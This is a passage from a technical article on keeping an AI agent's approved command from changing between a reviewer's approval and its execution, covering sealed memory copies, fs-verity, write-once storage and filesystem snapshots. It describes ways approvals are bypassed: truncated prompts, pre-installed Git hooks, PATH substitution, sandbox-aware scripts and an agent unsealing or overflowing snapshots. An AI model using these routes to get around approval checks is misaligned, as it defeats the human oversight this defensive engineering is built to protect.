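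Under these rules, OpenClaw would accept `sh ./deploy.sh` for approval because the command names exactly one file. It would refuse to run the script if someone changed `deploy.sh` after approval, but it would not detect the edit to `config.json`. Requiring exactly one file in the whole closure, rather than just in the command, would block almost everything, since even starting Python opens dozens of files.

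Refusal also inconveniences users. The documentation lists package scripts among the commands that OpenClaw refuses, and developers run these all day to test and build their projects. The documentation suggests using a sandbox, a separate machine, or a setting that allows the command without a prompt. Someone in a hurry may well choose the setting, which removes the review.

### Tracing a trial run

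Programs open files through system calls, so software that records those calls can list the files. Build tools already do this to work out what to rebuild after an edit. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) presents a tool that records each build process's system calls and sorts the files into inputs, which the process reads, and outputs, which it creates or writes. Developers also declare inputs by hand, and *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (2020) checks those declarations against the files the build opens.

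For an approval, the harness would copy the project, run `deploy.sh` on the copy in a sandbox with no network connection, and list every file the run read. The list would include `python3` and `.curlrc` even though `curl` could not connect to anything.

How much a trace catches depends on how the software records the calls. On Linux, the tool in *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) loads a substitute library into each program, and the library records every file the program opens. This misses programs with built-in libraries and programs that make system calls directly, as Go programs typically do. macOS blocks the technique for its own programs. The Linux feature ptrace avoids these gaps by intercepting the calls themselves, but *A model and framework for reliable build systems* (2012) reports "crippling overhead" when a single monitor handled every call. Build tools also filter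 their results in ways that can be wrong for approvals. The 2024 tool discards files outside the project, which would remove `python3` and `.curlrc` from the list.

Traces also pick up information that the program never uses. For example, programs often check whether a file exists with a call that also returns its modification time. The trace cannot show whether the program used that time, so a cautious system has to treat it as an input and report a change whenever someone saves the file, even if the contents are identical.

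A trace covers only the branches that the trial run took. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), a study of AI-written software, traced programs to find which packages they load, so it misses any package imported only under conditions that did not arise. The researchers assume that such packages are too rare to affect their overall results. That is reasonable for an average over many programs, but an approval concerns a single action, and an attacker can create the rare case on purpose.

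Freezing reduces this problem because a real run that receives exactly the same inputs as the trial takes the same branches and opens the same files. The trial can miss a branch only if the system did not hold some input constant, such as the clock, a random number, a network reply, or the order in which parallel processes finish. In the example, that input is the network. If `build.py` has to download a component, the download fails in the trial, and the trace omits every module that `build.py` would have loaded afterwards.

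Allowing the connection would solve that, but the trial would then upload the build before anyone had approved it. Even without a connection, the trial runs code that nobody has reviewed. A malicious script can test whether it has network access and open its suspicious files only if it does. The trial also delays the prompt. Since `build.py` loads a module three minutes into its run, the reviewer would not see the request until after 14:03.

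The harness could avoid most trial runs by reusing earlier traces. The build tool in *LaForge* (2021) saves a record of each build and traces a command again only when it needs to rerun it. The harness could likewise keep the list of files that the last deployment read and make a new list when any of those files changes. The list would still be incomplete if the earlier run had skipped a branch that reads other files, but a sandbox that blocks unlisted files would make the action fail when it tried to read one.

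### Capturing the project or the machine

A system that copies an entire area of the disk doesn't need a list of the inputs in that area. A copy of the project directory contains every project module that `build.py` could load, on any branch, and excludes any `json.py` that someone later adds to the original directory. The system can also copy the directory without interpreting the command, so a new script runner requires no new rule.

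The system then misses any input outside the area. The project directory, for example, holds neither `python3` nor `.curlrc`. Git hooks are normally inside it, in the hidden directory `.git`, but Git does not track that directory, so a system that copies only tracked files would miss the hooks. A Git setting can also point to hooks elsewhere on the disk.

A copy of the whole disk contains all of these, but not what running programs hold in memory, such as recent changes in a database server on the same machine. If the agent works in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, a snapshot can include the memory too. But no copy of one machine contains the replies other machines will send.

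A copy that covers many files takes up storage and can expose private data. A home directory may contain login keys, saved passwords and personal documents. The system has to guard the copy as carefully as the original and delete it when the request is over.

### Hooks that are there before the approval

Even a complete capture preserves any error that was already there. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) measured this in Claude Code, using agents with ordinary tasks and no attacker. In one test, the settings permitted only one command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a new version of the project with the label "wip". Git normally includes only the changes that the user has selected, but Wang had installed a hook that selects every changed file just before Git saves. Wang had also left an unrelated edit in a file of notes. The new version included the notes in 9 of 20 runs (45%, with a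 95% confidence interval of 26% to 66%).

The hook added the notes every time a commit went ahead, so it was more reliable than that figure suggests. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried to commit only the file it had worked on, and Claude Code blocked the command because it did not match the permitted text. In the remaining run, the agent did not try to commit anything. Wang planted this hook, so the result doesn't show how common such hooks are. The permission also came from a settings file, not from a person answering a prompt.

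Wang then designed a token that ties a permission to seven recorded details: the user, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the permitted scope and an expiry time. When Wang applied the token's rules to the recorded runs, the rate fell only from 45% to 40%. The token blocked one commit, in which the agent had added a harmless `git status` to the permitted command. In the other eight, every detail matched. The token worked well when a recorded detail differed, and blocked all 18 runs in which a second agent had used the first agent's permission.

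In another test, the settings permitted `cat`, which displays files, and Wang put a different program with the same name in a `PATH` directory that the shell searches first. In all 20 runs, the substitute started and wrote to a file. Wang did not try the token on this case but expected it to fail because the text of the command stays the same.

Freezing the inputs would prevent changes made to the hook or the notes after capture from affecting the commit. But in Wang's test, the hook and the edit were both there before capture, so the frozen copy would contain them and the commit would still include the notes. Freezing `PATH` and its directories would likewise preserve the false `cat`. Wang concludes that comparing a snapshot taken at approval with the state at execution would not have helped either, because the two would have matched in every case measured.

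Wang argues that the system should instead work out, before the approval, what the existing hooks and scripts will do, but did not build or test this. For actions that change only local files, the system could do this with a frozen copy. It can run the commit on the copy and list the files in the new version, so that the notes appear in the prompt. It could not preview the upload in `deploy.sh` this way, because the upload affects another machine.

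### Showing the reviewer what changed

Nobody can review 40,000 files before each approval, since it would take 111 hours at ten seconds a file. The person who approves `deploy.sh` may read three or four, so the frozen copy includes tens of thousands that nobody has looked at.

The approval prompt can also leave out part of the command, as in the OpenClaw release that Kumar tested. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (July 2026) describes another flaw, in which OpenClaw shortened very long commands on the approval screen but ran them in full.

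The system can give reviewers less to read by showing only what has changed since the last reviewed snapshot. It stores the files in that snapshot and a hash of each one. When the next request arrives, it hashes the newly captured files and lists those that have changed, appeared or disappeared. If someone reviewed a deployment yesterday and colleagues have made thirty edits since, at most thirty files differ. For a new request at 14:10, the system would show the old and new addresses in `config.json` side by side.

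Reviewing only the differences between snapshots works only if the first snapshot was sound. If people have reviewed all of the first snapshot and every set of differences since, they have reviewed everything in the latest one. But nobody reads all 40,000 files in the first snapshot, and a malicious function that was in `lib.sh` from the start never appears as a difference. A team can begin from a version that its members have already reviewed during their work, and check that outside packages match what their publishers released. That check establishes where a package came from, but not that its code is harmless.

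Even an accurate list of differences can mislead the reviewer. Changing one word in `config.json` may switch on code that has been in the project for months, but the list shows only the changed word. An attacker can also split a harmful change across two requests so that neither part looks wrong. An update to Python may alter thousands of files at once, many of which people can't read, so the prompt can show little more than the old and new version numbers.

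The system also needs a strict rule for what counts as reviewed. If it compares the next request with one that was refused, the changes that led to the refusal disappear from the next list. Changes also disappear if a reviewer approves them without reading them. One safeguard is to record which changes the reviewer opened and keep showing the others.

A trace of a trial run can help sort the differences for review. The system can freeze the whole project but show the changes to files that the trial run read first, then the rest. If the trace misses a module, the reviewer may overlook a change to it, but the action still runs the captured version.

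## Copying files into memory or storage that cannot be rewritten

After identifying which files to freeze, the system must store the copies where the agent can't write to them, even if the agent runs under the same user account as the harness. Linux can hold a copy in memory and block all further changes to it, even from the program that made it.

### Making a sealed copy

A sealed copy is a copy of a file that the operating system will not allow anyone to modify again. For `deploy.sh`, the harness makes and uses one as follows:

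1. It opens `deploy.sh` once and receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. The descriptor leads to the same file even if someone later puts a different one under that name.
2. It calls `memfd_create`, which creates an empty file in memory with no name in any directory. The harness has to request sealing in this call, because Linux otherwise rules it out for that file.
3. It copies the bytes into the new file and checks that it copied as many as it expected.
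4. It adds four seals. These stop anyone from changing the contents, lengthening the file, shortening it, or altering the set of seals.
5. It computes the hash of the sealed copy.
6. It builds the approval prompt from the sealed copy, and opens that copy if the reviewer asks to see the script.
7. After approval, it runs the copy through its descriptor, without looking up the name `deploy.sh` again.

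The harness needs all of these seals because each one blocks only certain operations. According to the Linux manual page *F_GET_SEALS(2const)*, a file with only the write seal can still shrink, so someone could cut off the script's last line. Seals belong to the file, not to a descriptor, so they apply to every program that has the file open. Nobody can remove a seal after it is set.

Running the copy by descriptor with `fexecve` prevents the substitution by name that Dean and Hu analysed. `fexecve` exists so that a program can check a file and then run that same file, but the manual page *fexecve(3)* warns that someone could still change the file's contents between the check and the call. It recommends setting permissions that keep malicious users from writing to the file. A seal is stronger because it also stops the file's owner from writing to it.

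### Programs that can still write to the copy

The harness must seal the copy before hashing it. Until the copy is sealed, another program with the same user account may be able to open and change it through `/proc`, a directory in which Linux lists each program's open files. The manual page *memfd_create(2)* gives opening the file through `/proc` as one way for two programs to share it. If the harness hashed the copy first, an agent could change a line before the seals took effect. The seals would then protect the altered script, while the approval record held the hash of the original. If the harness seals the copy first, any such change is already there when it computes the hash and builds the prompt, so the reviewer at least has a chance to see it.

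A program can also change a file through a memory mapping, which makes the file's contents part of the program's own memory. Anything it writes there goes into the file, even after it has closed the descriptor. Linux therefore refuses to add the write seal while any program has a shared writable mapping of the file. The harness should then fail closed, which means refusing to run an action if it can't complete a required check or capture. An attacker who keeps a mapping open can still block approvals but can't get altered code to run.

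Linux 5.1 introduced a weaker seal, `F_SEAL_FUTURE_WRITE`, which blocks new writes but leaves existing mappings writable. If the harness used only this seal, a background job that had mapped the copy before 14:00 could replace a line at 14:19, after the reviewer had read it.

Ordinary files on disk have a more general form of this problem. Linux checks permissions when a program opens a file, not at each write. If a background job opened `lib.sh` for writing at 13:50, it can keep writing after the harness has made the file read-only, renamed it, or moved it into a directory that nobody else can enter. A program can also pass an open file descriptor to the programs it starts or send it to another program over a local connection. A flaw disclosed in 2024 in the package manager Nix let such a descriptor stay open after Nix had begun treating the file as final.

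The harness should therefore copy originals into its store, never move them. It should create a new file that no other program can open, copy the bytes into it, close its writable descriptor, and reopen the file for reading before computing the hash.

Linux gives programs some protection by refusing to start one from a file that is still open for writing. This doesn't protect scripts that an interpreter opens as ordinary data, as `sh` does with `deploy.sh`. Some shells read a script piece by piece as they run it, so a process that still has the file open for writing could change the upload line while `build.py` is running.

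### How runc used sealed copies

The best-documented use of this method is in runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers. A container is a group of programs with its own files, isolated from the rest of the machine. In February 2019, runc's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2019-5736, that let a malicious container overwrite runc's own program file through `/proc`. The next time someone started a container, the altered runc could run with administrator rights outside any container.

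Sarai (2019) fixed this in *nsenter* by having runc open its own program file, copy it into memory, add the four seals and restart from the copy. A container that followed the same route through `/proc` then reached only the sealed copy. The main disadvantage, which Sarai named in the patch, is that each private copy uses its own memory, whereas Linux normally keeps one copy of a program's file in memory for everyone who runs it.

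Users noticed the extra memory within days. *Runc uses more memory during start up after the fix* (Random-Liu, 2019) compares versions from before and after the change. With an 11 MB build of runc, the lowest memory limit at which a small test container would run rose from 6 MB to 16 MB. With a 7.8 MB build, it rose from 4 MB, the lowest limit tried, to 10 MB. The copy counted towards the container's limit, so containers that had worked for years could fail to start.

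Later that month, Sarai proposed avoiding the copy with a read-only mount, which makes the original file available at a second location where programs can't write to it. This took no extra memory. But on busy servers, other system software reacted to every new mount, and runc removed the mounts in 2024 for performance reasons, according to its *Changelog*. The mounts also weren't fully safe, because a container with enough privileges could switch off the read-only setting and write to the original again, as Sarai explained in *dmz* under the username cyphar (2024).

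The developers went back to copying, then added a different kind of mount in version 1.2.0, in October 2024. An overlay filesystem combines several directories into one view. runc builds a temporary overlay that has no writable layer and runs its own program file through it, and a container can't turn the overlay into a writable one. Sarai's measurements for the change were:

| Protection | Run a whole container | Run one command in an existing container |
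|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 ms | 4.2 ms |
| Read-only overlay | 13.9 ms | 4.4 ms |
| Sealed copy | 22.6 ms | 13.0 ms |

Sarai found the size of the slowdown in the last column "a little suspect", but the copy added about nine milliseconds in both tests. That delay matters on a server that starts containers all day, but it is negligible when a reviewer takes twenty minutes to answer.

runc's code from mid-2026 tries the overlay first and makes a copy if the system doesn't support the overlay or runc lacks the necessary privileges. runc's *package exeseal* (2026) notes that a sealed memory file is the only kind of copy that runc can fully verify as safe. This is because a program can ask Linux which seals a file has. If it is given a temporary file on disk instead, it has no comparable way to confirm that nobody else can write to it.

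An approval system can't rely on the overlay, because the overlay still reads the original file. The container can't change the original through the overlay, but if someone edits the original directly, the overlay can show the edited version. According to a comment in runc's code, this is acceptable because anyone who could edit the original could replace runc with something malicious anyway. In the `deploy.sh` example, the colleague is allowed to edit `config.json`, so the edit at 14:08 could still reach the approved action.

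### What breaks when a script runs from a copy

A program like runc is a single file that works the same wherever it is, but scripts often depend on their location. To run the sealed copy of `deploy.sh`, the harness replaces `sh ./deploy.sh` with `sh /dev/fd/3`, where 3 is the copy's descriptor number. This changes the script's path but not its text.

The first line of `deploy.sh` is `. ./lib.sh`, which loads `lib.sh` from the working directory. If the harness starts the sealed script in the project directory, the script loads the live `lib.sh`, including any changes made after the approval prompt appeared. This doesn't cause an error, so users get no warning that `lib.sh` wasn't frozen.

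Many scripts instead load companion files from their own directory, with a line such as `. "$(dirname "$0")/lib.sh"`. `$0` is the script's path, so the sealed copy would look for `/dev/fd/lib.sh` and stop with an error. This is inconvenient but safer, because the live file doesn't run.

The harness could also seal `lib.sh`, with descriptor 4, and change the first line of the script to `. /dev/fd/4`, but the script it runs would then differ from the one the agent proposed. It would also have to redirect `config.json`, `build.py` and every module that `build.py` imports. Python normally looks for these modules in the script's own directory, and a copy of `build.py` in memory isn't in the project directory.

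This approach also doesn't scale to the whole project. Each sealed file needs a descriptor while the request is pending, and Linux limits how many a program can have open, often to about a thousand by default. Sealing all 40,000 files would use 4 GiB of memory for a single request.

If the command were `./deploy.sh` without `sh`, the script would need an interpreter line at the top, such as `#!/bin/sh`. Linux reads this line, starts the interpreter it names, and passes it the script's path, again something like `/dev/fd/3`. Programs usually mark their descriptors to close when a new program starts. If the harness does this, the descriptor closes before the interpreter can open the script, and the action fails with a "no such file" error. If the harness leaves the mark off, the script runs, but it and the programs it starts inherit a descriptor they don't need. The manual page *execveat(2)*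 notes that scripts which repeatedly start other scripts this way can run out of descriptors. Sealing the script also doesn't protect `/bin/sh`, which Linux still finds by name.

A copy has its own permissions, so the harness has to reproduce those of the original. Running `./deploy.sh` requires execute permission, while `sh ./deploy.sh` only requires permission to read the file. If the harness made every copy executable, it could run a script that could not have run on the live system. Some programs also check the permissions of the files they read. For example, `ssh` ignores a private login key that other users can read. On Linux 6.3 and later, runc adds a further seal that prevents anyone from changing whether the copy is executable.

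If `lib.sh` is a symbolic link to a file in a shared directory, opening it follows the link, so the sealed copy contains the shared file's text. This is usually the right result, but a script that checks where the link points will no longer find a link. When the harness copies a whole directory, it can keep the links or replace them with the files they point to. A link it keeps may contain a full path, such as `/home/ana/shared/lib.sh`, that still points to the live file outside the copy. If it replaces two links to the same file, they become separate files, and a change to one no longer appears in the other.

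Sealed memory files therefore work best for single programs and short, self-contained scripts. For a project like the example, the harness needs to copy the directory and keep its layout. A sandbox can then present the copy at the original path.

### Mixed copies of several files

When the harness copies files one after another, someone may change them partway through. Suppose the project has a second file, `config.sha256`, that holds the hash of `config.json`, so that programs can detect damaged settings. A colleague updates both files while the harness is preparing the prompt:

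| Time | Live `config.json` | Live `config.sha256` | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59:50 | Old settings | Hash of old settings | Copies `config.json` |
| 13:59:51 | New settings | Hash of old settings | Copies other files |
| 13:59:52 | New settings | Hash of new settings | Copies other files |
| 13:59:53 | New settings | Hash of new settings | Copies `config.sha256` |

The copied directory contains the old settings with the hash of the new ones, a combination that never existed in the live directory. Sealing and hashing the copied files doesn't help, because each one exactly matches its original at the moment the harness read it.

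In this case, a program that checks the hash will stop with an error, but other mixtures run with no sign of trouble. Suppose the colleague changes the `upload` function in `lib.sh` to empty the destination before uploading, and changes `config.json` to point to a new directory used for nothing else. The old pair and the new pair are each safe. But if the harness copies the old `config.json` and the new `lib.sh`, the script empties the old directory, which may contain other people's work. To catch this, a reviewer would have to read both files and notice that they don't belong together.

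A copy is unlikely to mix old and new versions of files when people edit them by hand. With thirty edits a day at random times, the chance that any edit falls within a ten-second copy is about 1%, and most single edits cause no harm. But switching Git branches can rewrite hundreds of related files within a second or two, and an agent may switch branches many times a day.

The harness can detect most copies that mix file versions from different moments by reading all the originals again after it finishes copying. If no file has changed between the two readings, all the copied versions existed together when the first reading ended. A file could change and then change back between readings, so the harness should compare the time of last change that Linux records for each file as well as the contents. If it finds a difference, it has to start again, and it may never finish while a background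 build keeps writing to the directory. A filesystem snapshot avoids this by capturing every file at the same moment.

### Read-only files on disk with fs-verity

A sealed memory file disappears when the last program using it closes it. An application built on Anthropic's software can exit while it waits for an answer and resume later, but it would lose any sealed copies that only it held. runc had a similar problem with an optional tool that kept one sealed copy for all containers to share. The tool had to run indefinitely, and runc's *memfd-bind* explains that if someone killed it, nobody could run runc until an administrator cleaned up. The developers removed the tool in a test release in March 2026.

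For longer waits, Linux can make a file on disk permanently read-only with fs-verity, which works on the ext4, f2fs and btrfs filesystems. Linux won't turn it on while any program has the file open for writing or has a writable mapping of it, so no program can keep write access it already had. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, attempts to open the file for writing then fail even if its permissions would allow them.

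When the harness turns the feature on, Linux divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs these hashes into blocks of their own, hashes those, and repeats this until a single block remains. The hash of that last block is the root. An 11 MB program has about 2,700 blocks. Their hashes fill 21 more, and the hashes of those 21 fit into one. This structure, called a Merkle tree, takes up about 90,000 bytes, less than 1% of the program's size.

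Each time Linux loads part of the file from disk, it checks that part against the tree, and the read fails if they don't match. This catches changes made after approval, including those made by a faulty or malicious disk. Linux can also report the file's digest, a hash computed from the root and details such as the file's size. This takes the same short time for a file of any size, so at t3 the harness can compare a very large program with the approved version without reading it all again.

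According to the documentation, fs-verity by itself detects only accidental corruption. Someone with write access to the directory can replace the protected file with a different one of the same name and enable fs-verity on that too. The harness therefore has to store the digest with the approval. At t3, it opens the file, gets the open file's digest, compares it with the stored one, and, if they match, runs the file through the same descriptor. If the harness makes another copy, that copy is unprotected until the harness enables fs-verity on it.

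The harness should use fs-verity on its own copy, not the original. If it protected the live `config.json`, a colleague whose editor saves in place would get an error, just as with a lock. Editors that save by writing a new file and renaming it to `config.json` would still work, but the new file would be unprotected.

### Write-once storage with retention locks

A team can also keep the frozen inputs on another machine, where neither the agent nor the user's own computer can alter them. Amazon's online storage service, S3, has a feature for this called Object Lock, which protects a particular version of a stored file until a date the team sets.

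AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers the lock in two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the version or change its lock. In compliance mode, not even the root user, who otherwise controls the whole account, can overwrite or delete the version or shorten its retention period. A user with the right permission can extend the period in either mode.

The harness has to record which version it stored as well as the object's name. Someone can upload a new version under the same name without changing the locked one, and S3 returns the newest version unless the request specifies another. To run a script, the harness also has to download it from S3, which creates an unprotected copy. It should therefore download the script into a memory file, seal the file, and compare its hash with the approved one before running it.

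This kind of storage is slower than a local copy because of the extra step, but it is useful for keeping evidence. If a deployment goes wrong, investigators can see months later exactly which `config.json` the reviewer approved, even if someone has since taken over the machine that ran the deployment.

Each method still leaves someone able to interfere:

| Where the copy is | What the protection blocks | Who can still get around it |
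|---|---|---|
| Sealed memory file | Any change to the contents, even by an administrator using ordinary file operations | Anyone who can stop the harness can destroy the copy. Anyone who controls the harness can make it run something else. |
| fs-verity file | Opening the file for writing, even by its owner | Anyone who can write to the directory can delete or replace the file. An administrator may also be able to change the stored digest, which would hide the replacement. |
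| Object Lock, governance mode | Overwriting or deleting the version without special permission | Users with that permission |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | Overwriting, deleting or unlocking the version early, by any user | Whoever can close the AWS account |

The last entry comes from KodeKloud's *Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3)*, which describes deleting the entire account as the only way to remove such an object early. The local protections also depend on the Linux kernel working correctly, so an attacker who found a flaw that allowed writing to read-only memory could alter even a sealed copy.

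Compliance mode can also keep a user's secrets in storage after the copy is no longer needed. If a team locks a copy of a home directory for five years, nobody can delete a login key from that copy when the request is over, so the owner has to replace the key on every system that accepts it.

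## Filesystem snapshots that share unchanged data

Some filesystems can freeze the whole 4 GiB project in the example without copying it. They record which stored data makes up each file at one moment, then write later changes elsewhere on the disk. Because they capture all the files at once, they also avoid the mix of older and newer files that can result when a harness copies files one after another.

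### How copy-on-write works

A disk holds data in numbered blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes. For each file, the filesystem keeps an entry that lists the blocks holding its contents. Two entries can list the same block, so many filesystems count the entries that list each block and reuse its space only when this reference count falls to zero.

Copy-on-write means that an original and its copy share data until someone modifies one of them. The filesystem then duplicates the modified part. It writes the new data to newly allocated blocks instead of overwriting the old data, according to *IT 4100*, a Utah Tech University course on storage.

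Suppose `config.json` fits in a single block, number 812, and the harness takes a snapshot just before it shows the prompt:

| Time | What happens | Block of the live file | Block of the frozen file | References to block 812 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | Nothing yet | 812 | None | 1 |
| Just before 14:00 | The harness takes the snapshot | 812 | 812 | 2 |
| 14:08 | The colleague saves the public server's address | 5340 | 812 | 1 |
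| 14:20 | The approved action reads the frozen file | 5340 | 812 | 1 |
| Later | The harness deletes the snapshot | 5340 | None | 0 |

At 14:08 the filesystem writes the new contents to a free block, 5340, and changes the live file's entry to list that block. The snapshot's entry still lists block 812, which still holds the test server's address. The result is the same if the colleague's editor writes a new file and renames it to `config.json`, because the snapshot keeps the old entry.

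The filesystem can take the snapshot without updating 40,000 entries because it also stores the entries in blocks, arranged as a tree in which each block points to the ones below it. According to *Subvolumes*, part of the documentation for the Linux filesystem Btrfs, a snapshot copies only the root of this tree, so both roots lead to the same entries. When the colleague edits `config.json`, Btrfs writes new versions of the block that holds the file's entry and of the blocks above it, up to the live root. The snapshot's root still leads to the old blocks.

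Overwriting part of a file normally takes no extra space, but if a snapshot shares the block, the filesystem has to write the new data to a new block. On a full disk, the colleague's save could therefore fail even though `config.json` hasn't grown. Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots* points out that the old blocks stay in use until someone deletes the snapshot, so a snapshot kept through a long wait takes up more and more space as files change. Damage to a shared block affects both the snapshot and the live file, so a snapshot doesn't protect against a failing disk or an administrator who writes to the disk directly.

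### From single files to whole machines

Linux systems offer copy-on-write at several levels. The methods differ in how much they capture and in who can use them.

| Method | What it captures | All files at one instant? | Privileges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-file clone | One file | No | Permission to read the file |
| Btrfs snapshot | One subvolume, a directory tree set up for separate capture | Yes | Ownership of the subvolume, and usually root (administrator) rights to delete the snapshot |
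| ZFS snapshot | One or more datasets, ZFS's equivalent of subvolumes | Yes | Usually root |
| Overlay | Only changes made through the overlay | No | Root, or a restricted mode for ordinary users |
| Block-device snapshot | A whole disk volume | Yes | Root |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | Memory, and in some systems the disk | Yes, while the machine is paused | Control of the host computer |

A single-file clone, or reflink, is a new file that shares its blocks with an existing one. The Linux manual page *FICLONE(2const)* says that cloning is atomic with regard to concurrent writes, so no program can change the file partway through the cloning. Both files must be on the same filesystem, which must support shared blocks. Btrfs and XFS do, but ext4, a very common Linux filesystem, doesn't.

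The harness has to clone the project's files one at a time, so it can still end up with an old `config.json` and a new `lib.sh`. Cloning is much faster than copying, which makes this less likely. Copy-on write protects each clone from edits to the original, but the clone is an ordinary file that its owner can write to, so the harness has to prevent direct edits another way, such as with fs-verity on Btrfs.

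ZFS, another copy-on-write filesystem, can also clone files, but according to Debian's *ZFSCONCEPTS(7)*, it can't clone blocks it has not yet written to disk. An agent often asks to run a script seconds after editing it, so the harness may have to wait for the write to finish or make an ordinary copy.

#### Btrfs and ZFS snapshots

Btrfs snapshots whole subvolumes, and the snapshot command fails on an ordinary directory. The team must therefore create the project as a subvolume in advance or snapshot the larger subvolume that contains it. Btrfs leaves out any nested subvolumes and puts empty directories in their place. If the project keeps its Python packages in a nested subvolume, the snapshot won't include them, and `build.py` may stop with an error or load different versions from elsewhere on the machine. The harness can snapshot each nested subvolume separately, but it will take those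 snapshots at different times.

Btrfs snapshots are writable unless the harness asks for a read-only one, and the snapshot's owner can turn the read-only setting off. A snapshot of a user's project normally belongs to that user, so an agent running under the same account could make it writable, change `deploy.sh`, and set it back to read-only. The harness should keep the snapshot in a directory that the agent's account cannot enter, which usually requires a helper program with root rights. According to Btrfs's July 2026 manual, only root can delete a snapshot unless an administrator has enabled a mount option that lets other users do so, so the helper also has to delete old snapshots.

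ZFS snapshots are always read-only. According to OpenZFS's *ZFS-SNAPSHOT(8)* (2021), they include every change made by system calls that succeeded before the snapshot was taken. One command can capture a dataset and every dataset nested inside it at the same moment, which avoids the gap in Btrfs.

An action that writes files needs a ZFS clone, which is a writable filesystem that starts with the snapshot's contents. ZFS won't delete a snapshot while a clone of it exists, so the version the reviewer saw remains available as long as the action's copy does. An administrator can give an ordinary user the right to take snapshots, but according to Debian's *ZFS-ALLOW(8)*, this right also requires permission to mount filesystems, which Linux reserves for root.

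#### Overlays

An overlay filesystem, which runc uses to protect its own program file, can also have a writable layer. Programs then see one directory that combines a lower layer, such as the project, with an upper layer that is empty at first. When a program first opens a file in the lower layer for writing, Linux copies the whole file to the upper layer and makes the change there. If a program deletes a lower-layer file, Linux adds a marker to the upper layer to hide the file.

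The overlay protects the project from the action, but changes to the project can still affect the action. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* compares an overlay to copying the whole directory, except that Linux copies each file only when something first writes to it through the overlay. By 14:08 nothing has written to `config.json` that way, so there is no copy of it, and at 14:20 the script may well read the colleague's edited version. Even that isn't guaranteed, because Linux's rules don't allow changes to a lower layer while the overlay is in use and leave the result undefined.

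The harness can solve this by using a read-only snapshot as the overlay's lower layer. The action then reads the frozen files and writes to the upper layer. The overlay can also store the fs-verity digest of a lower file, so that reading the file fails if someone has changed it. This stops an altered script from running, but as with other comparisons, the approved version doesn't run either.

*Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agents' programs, works similarly but needs neither root nor a mount. A supervising process intercepts the program's file operations, sends writes to an upper directory, and looks in both layers for reads. When the program ends, the harness can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for later. A person could therefore review the result of a code change before it reaches the project. With `deploy.sh`, the upload would already have happened before that review.

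#### Disk volumes and virtual machines

Linux can also take a snapshot of the disk volume beneath a filesystem, which works even with ext4. The live volume keeps its old layout. Before a program overwrites data on it, Linux copies the old data to a separate store. To read the snapshot, Linux takes the old versions of changed parts from the store and everything else from the live volume.

This store has a fixed size. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device-mapper snapshot support* gives an example in which a 1 GiB volume has a 100 MiB store and Linux saves old data in 8 KiB pieces, so the store holds fewer than 12,800 pieces. If a background build changes more pieces than the store can hold while the request waits, Linux disables the snapshot and reading it returns errors. The approved action then can't run from altered data, but an agent could cancel anyone's pending approval by writing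 enough to the disk.

The host computer takes virtual-machine snapshots from outside the machine, so the harness needs no special rights inside it, and an agent running there normally can't reach the snapshots. The agent and its tools have to run in the virtual machine from the start.

### Running deploy.sh from a snapshot

With the project in a Btrfs subvolume, the harness can handle the request like this:

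1. Just before 14:00, it takes a read-only snapshot of the project and builds the prompt from it.
2. At 14:02 the reviewer asks to see `config.json`. The harness opens the snapshot's version, which has the test server's address.
3. At 14:08 the colleague saves the public server's address in the live file, without any error or delay.
4. At 14:20 the reviewer approves. The harness makes a second, writable snapshot from the first, because `build.py` needs to write to `release/`.
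5. It runs `sh ./deploy.sh` with the second snapshot as the working directory. The script finds `lib.sh`, `config.json` and `build.py` there and uploads the build to the test server.

The script's text stays the same, and relative names such as `./lib.sh` still work, which they don't when the harness seals each file separately. A background job that opened `lib.sh` for writing at 13:50 can keep writing, but its writes go to the live file and don't change the snapshot.

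Anything outside the subvolume is still live, including `python3` and `.curlrc`. If `build.py` refers to a file by its full path, such as `/home/ana/project/config.json`, it also reads the live version unless a sandbox puts the snapshot at that path. The output is in the second snapshot's `release/` directory, so the harness has to merge it into the live project if anyone needs it there.

### Half-written files and unfinished transactions

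A snapshot contains only what programs have written to the filesystem. If the reviewer has edited `config.json` without saving, the snapshot won't include the changes they see in their editor. A snapshot can also capture a file partway through a write. Some editors save a file by emptying it and then writing the new text, and a snapshot taken between those steps contains an empty file. If a background build is partway through writing a 10 MB file, the snapshot might contain only the first 6 MB.

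A snapshot can also be taken between two related changes. In the earlier example, a colleague updated `config.json` and, a second later, the file that holds its hash. Copying the files one by one combined the old settings with the new hash, which a snapshot can't do. But a snapshot taken between the two saves would contain the new settings with the old hash, because the files were in that state for about a second.

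A snapshot is crash-consistent if its files are in a state that a sudden crash could have left behind. Databases can usually recover from such a state. Before a database changes its main file, it typically records the change in a separate log. When it next starts, it uses the log to complete or undo any unfinished transaction. Recovery depends on the snapshot capturing both files at the same instant, which may not happen if they are in different Btrfs subvolumes. The database also has to write to its files to recover, so it may not open in a read-only snapshot.

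By default, Btrfs can keep recent changes in memory for up to 30 seconds, and a power failure would lose them. Btrfs writes these changes to disk before it takes a snapshot, so the snapshot includes all completed file operations, according to its page on mount options. Writing them can take a while after a large build, but the snapshot itself is then nearly instantaneous.

A snapshot of a disk volume needs a similar step, because it contains only data that has already reached the volume. The Linux manual page *fsfreeze(8)* describes a command that halts new access to a filesystem and leaves a stable image on the disk. LVM, the usual Linux tool for managing volumes, freezes the filesystem automatically when it takes a snapshot, but this doesn't make a database finish its transaction.

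An application-consistent snapshot avoids capturing unfinished work because running programs prepare for it. For example, the harness has the database finish its current transactions and write pending data to disk, takes the snapshot, and then lets the database continue. The pause can be short, but each program needs its own command for this, and many have none.

The harness can sometimes recognise unfinished work without a program's help. Git, for example, keeps a file called `index.lock` in its hidden directory while it switches branches. The harness can take a snapshot and look for that file in it. If the file is there, Git was probably still rewriting the project's files, and the harness should discard the snapshot and take another. Checking the live directory beforehand would be less reliable, since Git could start just after the check.

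### When memory and files disagree

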